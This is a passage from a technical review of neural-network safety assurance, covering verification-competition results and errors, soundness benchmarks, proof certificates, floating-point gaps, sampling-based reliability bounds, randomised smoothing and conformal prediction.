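| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 (exact) | Wrong, 2025 (tolerance) | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
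|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 2,637 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 2,679 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 | 559 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 1,991 | 0 |

NNV solved the fewest questions in 2025 but ranked fifth under exact scoring, because every benchmark counts equally, no matter how many questions it contains.

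SobolBox gave most of the wrong answers in 2025 because it relies on sampling. It tests inputs spread evenly over the region, searches around the most extreme outputs for worse ones, and answers "true" if the range it has found contains no violation, though the real range may be wider. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet the competition scores them as proofs. On the image-generator benchmark in 2026, the organisers accepted 19 of SobolBox's answers and rejected two, for a total of −110 points. Nine of the accepted answers were "proofs", one more than any other tool produced. The extra one scored 10 points because no competitor had a counterexample to it.

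NNV can also use a statistical method on large networks, which its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees. So a result of "true" can reflect a proof, a statistical estimate, or a thorough search that found no counterexample.

Agate, one of six tools new in 2026, gave 955 wrong answers, which Ladner and colleagues attribute at least partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the organisers accepted 85 of Agate's proofs and none of its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is a false alarm, which an engineer would discover by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look again. The organisers penalise both equally, and the published totals do not separate them. The other 12 tools gave 180 wrong answers against 24,126 that the organisers accepted, so detected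 errors are uncommon, but they also occur in leading tools and on established benchmarks. The winner gave one wrong answer, and on ACAS Xu, which researchers have studied since 2017, nnenum gave one and ACT three.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions without a recorded error. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Its result is good evidence that verifiers can now be built quickly, but weaker evidence that Vibecheck is sound, because the competition checks only the answers and not the code.

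### Tools that answer different questions

When two verifiers differ on a question, usually one has answered it and the other has not. Contradictory answers are much less common. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier, using about 17 years of computing time. Of 2,500 questions about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five verifiers that run on CPUs, but only 42 were solved by all five. Of the same questions, 2,308 were solved by at least one of the three verifiers that run on GPUs, and 948 by all three.

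Whether an engineer gets an answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of tool. König found that even the strongest tools each solved questions that others could not, so running several is worthwhile. The same figures also show how little cross-checking takes place. When only one tool can prove a property, no second proof confirms the result, and if the property is actually false, the error will be exposed only if someone finds a counterexample.

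König left every tool on its default settings, as a typical user would. Competitors see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. Some also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 25 in the two tracks of the 2025 competition. A company that applies one of these tools to its own network should expect worse performance than the competition results suggest.

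### Counterexamples that hold on one machine and not on another

While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found inputs that violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the hardware rounded differently. For example, if a specification requires an output of at most 1.5, the machine running the tool might compute 1.5000002 and the organisers' machine 1.4999998 for the same input.

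Exact scoring rejected a counterexample if its output fell even slightly short of a violation, while the second scoring accepted it if the output came within one millionth of one. Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the ranking hardly changed, except that fifth and sixth place swapped. The error counts changed much more, with SobolBox going from 55 wrong answers to 437 and NNV from 0 to 19.

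For every tool, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong answers rose, because every added error was a reported proof that a borderline counterexample now contradicted. Some of those proofs may have been right, since a property that is true as written can become false once near misses within the tolerance count as violations. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both be correct, one for the original property and one for the relaxed version. Of the 437 answers marked wrong, exact scoring had already rejected 55, and the other 382 depended on differences of a millionth or less, so the total is not simply a count of mathematical mistakes.

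Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed versions of the software. If that output violates the specification, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools. This rule is sensible for a contest, but it does not settle which tool is right in a borderline case, because the reference computation also rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict may still depend on the implementation.

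### Problems with known answers

In 2023, cross-checking failed to catch unsound results from Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou reported a proof for every question in a benchmark of small vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. The results were later found to be unsound because of problems in the way Marabou used an external solver. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark in 2026.

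*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and addresses it by training networks to contain counterexamples that only the researchers know about. For a given input, they picked a random point within the permitted distance ε and a wrong label for it. They then trained the network to give that label at the chosen point and the right label at every other nearby point that an attack program tried.

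These two aims conflict, and the first attempts at training struggled to settle. Two changes helped:

- The researchers limited how strongly the network could prefer the wrong label, since a large preference made the planted point easier for an attack to find.
- They kept the attacks from recent rounds in the training data, because correcting the newest errors tended to bring back old ones.

They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find or that the network classified correctly. They planted no counterexample for about half the inputs, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

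The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. A tool that reports "true" for any of those 206 cases is wrong, whatever other tools report. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. One of the researchers, Huan Zhang, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

SoundnessBench covers only local robustness, and a tool that passes may have bugs in code that the benchmark's networks never exercise. Still, it tests for false proofs, the failure that matters most for safety, without relying on a competing tool to find the error. VNN-COMP includes a version with 60 questions. The organisers have so far said only that they will explore scoring such benchmarks against the known answers. Under the published rules, a false proof could therefore still earn points if every tool missed the hidden counterexample.

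Verifiers can also be tested on properties known to be true. When a problem in the competition goes unsolved, the tools' bounds may have been too loose, or the property may be false and nobody found the counterexample. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) removes this doubt by constructing networks for which a mathematical argument settles in advance whether they are robust. Tests of five leading verifiers on these problems revealed an implementation bug and several concerns about numerical tolerances. Different problems strained different parts of the tools, such as their arithmetic, the tightness of their bounds or their search through cases, so developers can learn what specifically to fix, which they can't learn from a total score.

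### Proofs that another program can check

Known-answer tests can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot show that there are none. Proof certificates make this limitation less important. The verifier outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check, so the user has to trust only the checker.

The small network with three ReLUs shows what a certificate contains. In the case where x₁ ≥ x₂, the verifier had established that y ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. A counterexample to y ≤ 1.5 would therefore need

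1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ > 1.5

The inputs also satisfy x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0. Multiplying the first of these by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, then adding them, gives

1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 1.5

This contradicts the line above, so no counterexample exists in this case. The certificate for this step is the two multipliers, 1.5 and 0.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. For a longer proof, the certificate lists every split into cases and gives the multipliers for each final case. The verifier may need hours to find them, but the checker only multiplies and adds, and it can use exact fractions. Since a false property has no valid certificate, a bug in the verifier can at worst leave the user without a proof.

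Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou's proofs and certified the checker itself. They also see it as a way to bring results about neural networks into theorem provers, programs that mathematicians and engineers use to build large proofs step by step. An engineer could then combine a fact about the network with facts about the car's brakes and motion.

The obstacle is adoption. Each certificate format is tied to a particular verifier, as Zhou and colleagues note, so a checker for Marabou does not help users of a tool that produces no certificates. The VNN-COMP organisers described requiring certificates as a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026. A manufacturer defending a safety case has more reason than a competition to insist on certificates, because it must convince an assessor who has no particular reason to trust the tool.

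### The ideal network and the program that runs

Even if a verifier has no bugs and its certificate is valid, the network running in a car may still violate the property, because the proof usually ignores how the car's computer rounds numbers.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate this with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

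SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

For positive x, increasing x never makes x/(x + 1) smaller in exact arithmetic, but it can make the computed result smaller in the common 32-bit number format. For x = 15, the computer returns exactly 0.9375. For x = 15.00000286, the exact answer is very slightly higher, but the computer returns a lower value, 0.93749994.

The fault comes from adding 1. The numbers the format can represent are about 0.00000095 apart between 8 and 16, and twice as far apart between 16 and 32. Adding 1 to 15.00000286 gives a value above 16 that falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the computer rounds it up. This makes the denominator slightly too large and the result slightly too small.

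The rounding error is less than one part in ten million and would do no harm in most situations. It can matter when an output lies very close to a limit, as with the disputed counterexamples in the competition, or when small errors build up over many layers. Finding out whether it does requires an analysis of the whole program. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because the network in the car would still round. Szász and colleagues proved that soundness for the ideal network does not carry over to the deployed one, and they demonstrated the problem in every verifier they tested.

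One remedy they mention is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as 1/65,536. Addition is then exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order of additions no longer matters. Multiplication still rounds, but by no more than a known amount, which a verifier can include in its bounds. Engineers have to convert the network and make sure that no total grows too large. For a small controller, this work seems worth doing to get a proof that applies to the running system.

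The two versions can differ in more than rounding. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in a standard format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this format has no formal definition of what its operations compute. The documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, only as an operation that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For several other operations, it refers readers to existing software libraries. A verifier and a car's software could both follow the documentation and still compute different results.

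Specifications had a similar problem. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for use in several programming languages. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

### Verifying the code itself

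The most direct way to address all of these gaps is to verify the program that will run. General-purpose software verifiers already do this for ordinary C programs. The programmer adds an assertion, such as "if x₂ is at least x₁, then SoftSign(x₂) is at least SoftSign(x₁)", and the tool searches for inputs that make it fail. These tools are designed to follow the computer's rounding rules, so they should be able to find the SoftSign error.

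Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 small C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct verdict for each program is known. Some are safe or unsafe by construction, and others could be tested exhaustively because a single 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible values. The researchers ran each tool with the settings its developers had chosen for the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the main competition for software verifiers.

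On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. Roughly one verdict in five was therefore wrong, although results varied widely between tools. No tool could reliably check more than one layer at a time. By contrast, α,β-CROWN has proved properties of an idealised network with 138 million parameters. So engineers currently have to choose between a proof about a large idealised network and an unreliable check of a small piece of real code.

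One suspected cause was the C mathematical library, which supplies functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. Its exact results differ between systems, and the verifiers do not fully support it. Manino and colleagues added explicit code for these functions, taken from two public libraries, to the test programs. The verifiers' results barely improved, which suggests that the main difficulty is the networks' arithmetic. This is consistent with an earlier study, in which software verifiers could not show that two methods of matrix multiplication give the same result once the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

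Most of the tools improved dramatically within a year of the benchmark's first version, which the same group released in 2023. The second version, released in late 2025, has had a more moderate effect so far. When the researchers ran releases of one tool, ESBMC, going back to 2018, some newer releases did worse than older ones, so a company that relies on such a tool would need to repeat its checks after every update. SV-COMP adopted the benchmark in its 2026 edition and now tests software verifiers on neural-network code every year.

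## Statistical guarantees from sampling

Engineers can avoid most of the obstacles that verifiers face by running the finished system many times and counting its failures. Each trial runs the real code on the real hardware, including any rounding errors, and engineers don't need access to the weights. But a sample covers only some of the possible inputs, so any conclusion about the rest is probabilistic.

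### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a braking system fails with probability p each time it meets a pedestrian, and that the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p at 95% confidence, engineers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

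p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 trials without a failure, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the system fails at most once in 10,000 encounters. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such sets of trials would be free of failures. For 99% confidence, the engineers would need about 46,000 trials without a failure.

Modest targets need few trials. SMIRK's makers allowed it to miss 7% of nearby pedestrians, and 42 independent trials without a miss would support that figure. Very small samples support almost nothing, however. Kidd and Spivey drove each car at most three times in each condition, and three clean runs only rule out failure rates above 63%. (The exact formula gives this number, since 3/n is too crude for such a small n.)

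One failure weakens the bound considerably. The engineers now need the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures or one is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If one of n trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 4.74/n. For 30,000 trials, one failure raises the bound from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300, and a second would raise it to one in 4,800. A team that expects a failure can plan for 47,400 trials, which would still support a bound of one in 10,000 if exactly one fails.

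The team has to choose that plan in advance. Suppose it intends to stop after 30,000 clean trials but, if one fails, continues to 47,400 and accepts the system if there are no more failures. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 encounters then has two ways to pass, and a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the team repairs the fault, it has a different system and has to start the trials again.

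### Targets of one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this target as reasonable because it implies roughly a one-in-ten chance that a given critical system will ever fail catastrophically in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the target takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the system.

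Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten.

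Faster testing helps only some systems. If a system takes one input a day and testers can feed it ten a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A flight controller already takes ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time. A data centre can run a camera network on stored images far faster than a car could collect them, but someone has to establish the right answer for each image. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than computing it.

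Because testers normally repair the faults they find, they could estimate a program's future reliability by extrapolating from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

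Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that show up often are found early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculated that, for an observer with no prior beliefs about the system, t hours without failure give an even chance of another t hours without failure. To have even odds on a billion hours, the observer would need to see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

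None of this is specific to neural networks, since both papers concern ordinary software. The problem has also existed in official guidance for years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, although another part of the standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

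### How many miles a driverless car would need

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

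One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a death is quite likely even if the cars are good. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of passing. Cars twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and cars ten times as safe 74%. So 275 million is a minimum, and Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two harder tasks:

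| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, with no failures, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show that cars 20% better than humans are better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. For deaths, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive for about 500 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a company can realistically collect enough evidence about them, particularly if it counts the crash records of cars already in service.

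The calculation still has critics. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini defending the calculation's conclusion for the case where accident-free miles are the only evidence. Strigini also pointed out the underlying assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

### Why the assumptions fail for learned systems

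The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the mix of test cases matches actual use, and the system doesn't change. All three conditions are hard to meet with learned systems.

Camera data are rarely independent. Suppose a team tests its network on 30,000 images, 100 from each of 300 encounters with pedestrians, and finds no errors. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same light, so the network will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If this always happens, the team has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on its error rate is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. How much the bound weakens depends on how similar the frames are, which can't be determined from the number of images.

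A sampling bound can be misleading if the test doesn't match the operational profile, the mix of conditions the system meets in use. Suppose the system fails once in 100,000 encounters by day and once in 1,000 at night. If 1% of the test encounters are at night, the overall failure rate in the test is about one in 50,000, and 30,000 trials have a 55% chance of producing no failures. The team then reports an upper bound of one in 10,000. If 30% of the encounters in actual use are at night, the real rate is about one in 3,300, three times the bound.

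Ordinary software has this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to the other. With a learned system, it is also hard to know which differences between environments matter. For example, an engineer testing a pedestrian detector would think to test it in darkness, but probably not on pedestrians with reflective strips on their limbs.

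Learned systems also change often, and retraining may adjust every weight, so trials of the old network are at best indirect evidence about the new one. When a programmer corrects one line of ordinary code, reviewers can sometimes argue that the rest behaves as before, though Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in ordinary software there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. The RAND calculation requires a car's software to stay unchanged for 12.5 years, which few companies would allow.

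Testing several versions of a network and reporting only one that passes overstates the confidence the test gives. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each of which fails at exactly the rate the test is meant to exclude, and tests each on fresh data at 95% confidence. Each network has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team ships a network that passed and reports only its result, the stated 95% confidence is wrong because it ignores the other 19 tests.

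### A statistical certificate for regulators

Regulators could use sampling as a formal test for approval. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that the main AI regulations require acceptable risk without giving a number for it or a way to measure it. In their scheme, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must tolerate. The developer must then show by sampling that the failure rate within that range is at most δ. This separates the political decision about risk from the measurement, and an independent laboratory can repeat the test without access to the model's weights.

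The measurement relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies of it. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a set threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

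RoMA gets more out of a sample than the 3/n rule allows by fitting a curve to it. It can estimate the probability of failures rarer than any in the sample, provided the curve still fits far out in the tail, where there are few or no data to check it. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact counts on the small ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In a test of language models with typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a bell curve, yet one estimate was 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

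Levy and Perl nevertheless propose a target of one in a billion for their example, an emergency braking system, for which they report no measurements. They say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. For a margin t and an error probability α, it requires

n ≥ ln(1/α)/(2t²)

With t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 70,000 years at a million images a second. The failure-free formula requires 4.6 billion trials for the same target because, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, it is designed for rare failures.

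The example also leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses from the start, because the procedure samples only pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly, then measures how often a disturbance changes the answer. The target is a rate per hour of driving, while the test measures a rate per disturbed image, so one has to be converted to the other. Levy and Perl suggest dividing the permitted risk among hazards such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. This is sensible, but it again requires knowing the operational profile.

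The paper acknowledges that random sampling can miss a narrow group of dangerous inputs, that the certificate lapses if conditions move outside ε, and that every material update requires a new test. The division of labour between regulator and developer seems the more durable part of the proposal, since a regulator could adopt it with a different statistical method and a target that testing can reach.

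### Randomised smoothing

Testing a network on a random sample gives little assurance against an opponent who searches for the one disturbance that fools it. Randomised smoothing addresses this case by adding noise. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a second classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with random noise added to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

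If f gives the winning answer on a fraction p of all noisy copies, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning answer loses most ground if f divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, its share of the copies is still

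Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

At d = 0.3 this gives 75%. At d = 0.64 it falls to 50%, and beyond that point another answer could be more likely. The only property of f that the argument uses is p, so it works for a network of any size or design.

The distance is measured in a straight line, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change a single value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each. An attacker who changes all 150,000 values of a typical colour photograph equally can change each by less than half a step.

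Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, if 90,000 of the copies agree, the bound is slightly below 0.9 and the certified radius drops from 0.64 to 0.63. If all of them agree, the failure-free bound applies again, and the radius can't exceed about 1.9, however robust g really is.

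The 99.9% therefore refers to the random noise drawn while certifying one image. If someone repeated the procedure on that image with fresh noise, at most one run in 1,000 would return a radius that is too large. Otherwise, the result covers every disturbance within the radius, including any designed by an attacker. The probability does not apply to other images, and it is not the chance that the answer is correct.

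The method lowered accuracy considerably. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, g classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With the settings that worked best for a radius of 2, the figures were 57% and 19%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on the researchers' graphics card. Classifying an image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but g then returned no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

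*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that even an error probability below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. But in the example with 90,000 agreeing copies, lowering the error probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million, with no extra samples, reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Deterministic verifiers can also be wrong, and researchers have caught leading ones proving false properties. The more serious objection in *LipNeXt* is that certifying one image requires running a network tens of thousands of times, which rules out certifying each frame in a moving car.

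### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction shows which answers are plausible for a particular case by returning a set of labels instead of a single one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which needs a trained model and n labelled cases that the model has not seen.

For each of these calibration cases, the engineer computes a score that is high when the model does badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. To cover the truth with probability 1 − α, the engineer sorts the scores from low to high and takes as the threshold the one at position

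⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. Suppose the 900th score is 0.85. The prediction set for a new image then contains every label with a score of at most 0.85, which means every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.55 to "pedestrian", 0.30 to "cyclist", 0.10 to "road sign" and 0.05 to "other", the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

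The proof is short. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are put in order. The chance that it lands in the first 900 is 90%, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct label. (Ties can only increase the chance.)

This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model makes the sets less useful. If the scores were random noise, each set would contain about 90% of all the labels, chosen at random. A braking system must also choose how to respond when a set contains both "pedestrian" and "road sign", and the theorem doesn't cover that decision.

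The 90% figure is an average over both the draw of the calibration cases and the draw of the new case. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the result is not conditional on the calibration cases a team actually has, but a team collects these cases once and then uses the same threshold thousands of times. Angelopoulos and Bates show that with about 1,000 calibration cases, a team's actual coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Nearly half of teams would end up below 90%, though usually not by much.

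Averaging over new cases can hide a far larger problem, such as complete failure on one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for the first group and never for the second, coverage is exactly 90%. The second group could be pedestrians at night. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) makes the same point about robots, noting that a robot that receives bad predictions doesn't benefit from the very precise predictions other robots receive.

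A guarantee for each individual case would be much more valuable, but no useful one is possible without further assumptions. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites the known result that the only general way to achieve it is to return every possible label. Engineers can instead get a guarantee for each group of cases, such as day and night, by calibrating separately for each. They need to know in advance which groups matter and find enough cases in each. A thousand cases per group would again keep coverage within about two percentage points of the target.

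### When the data change

The proof of conformal coverage fails if new cases come from a different source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. On held-out patients from the original dataset, four of the five met the target. On a second group of patients, from the demonstration version of a hospital database, coverage was between 21% and 25% for all five. Picking one of the two possible labels at random would have covered the true label half the time.

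The fifth model reached only 80% on the original data. The study attributes this to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but that explanation is doubtful because the theorem holds for any scores. Chance or a mistake in the set-up seems more likely.

The damage from a shift can vary widely between tasks. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight classification tasks on supply-chain data through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight went through the same change over the same months, but coverage fell by less than 1% in some and by more than 70% in others. Standard statistical tests detected the shift in all eight, but their results barely correlated with the loss of coverage (0.19 at most), so they are of limited use to an operator who needs to tell a harmless shift from a disastrous one. The study suggests that heavy dependence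 on a single input is a warning sign, which engineers can check for before release. Eight tasks are too few to establish this, but a model that relies heavily on one input could plausibly fail when the meaning of that input changes.

Theory can bound the loss of coverage if the size of the shift is known. *C-GRPO* (2026) measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one event. It proves that coverage falls by at most this distance plus a small term that depends on the size of the calibration set. With a target of 88% and a distance of 0.1, coverage stays at roughly 78% or more. In an experiment, a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems kept its coverage above this limit even on graduate-level science questions.

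To use the theorem, engineers would have to know the distance before the new conditions arrive. For images, the distance may be close to 1, since hardly any photograph of a snowy road could have come from a summer dataset. The theorem then allows coverage to fall to zero. One of the kidney models lost 76 percentage points of coverage, which implies that the two groups of patients were at least about 0.76 apart.

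*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's failures. This could help when new failures resemble earlier ones, but there is less reason to trust the second model on failures unlike any in either model's training data.

### Whether "guarantee" is the right word

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on certified robustness, that the language of guarantees misleads users and may amount to "security theater". As with any proof of local robustness, the certified answer may be wrong, for example when an attacker has already altered an image and the network confidently misclassifies it. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a useless classifier that returns the same label for every input, with a winning share of 75% under noise. With σ = 0.5, every input gets a certificate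 with a radius of 0.34.

They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for attacks, and that a company may drop other defences because it believes the word "guaranteed". They think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. This goes a little too far, because a certificate does rule out a whole class of attacks, whatever method the attacker uses, if the operator knows that the image was clean and its label correct. However, the operator usually knows neither when the system is in use.

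Conformal prediction raises a similar dispute. The kidney study attributes its results to mismatched data and "not a failure of the conformal method itself". That is mathematically correct, since the theorem never applied to the second group of patients, but a doctor who had read "90% coverage" would still have been badly misled. The label would be less misleading if it included the population the calibration cases came from and the date they were collected.

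Some researchers now openly accept weaker guarantees in exchange for less demanding methods. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes replacing robustness certificates with marginal guarantees, which hold on average, as in conformal prediction. An average may be enough for a manufacturer who needs a failure rate for a whole fleet. It is a poor substitute for a certificate when attackers choose the inputs, because they will concentrate on cases where the system does worse than average.

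Labelled test data can show whether a certified answer is also correct, which the certificate alone cannot. Cohen and colleagues counted an ImageNet image towards their 49% only if the smoothed classifier's answer was both certified and right. They tested 500 images, so the figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. That error comes from the choice of images, whereas the 99.9% confidence in each certificate concerns the random sampling of noise. Both numbers apply only to photographs like those in ImageNet.

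## Experiments on testing and simulation

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If a braking network fails once in 10,000 encounters, testers who draw encounters at random will need 10,000 of them, on average, to see one failure. Most testers therefore pick inputs that seem likely to cause failures. They then need a way to recognise wrong answers without asking a person to label every image, and to judge when they have tested enough.

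### Neuron coverage

For ordinary software, a common measure of thoroughness is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. If no test runs a line, no test can reveal a bug in it. The measure is nearly useless for a neural network, since almost any input goes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the systems they tried, one random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead:

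neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

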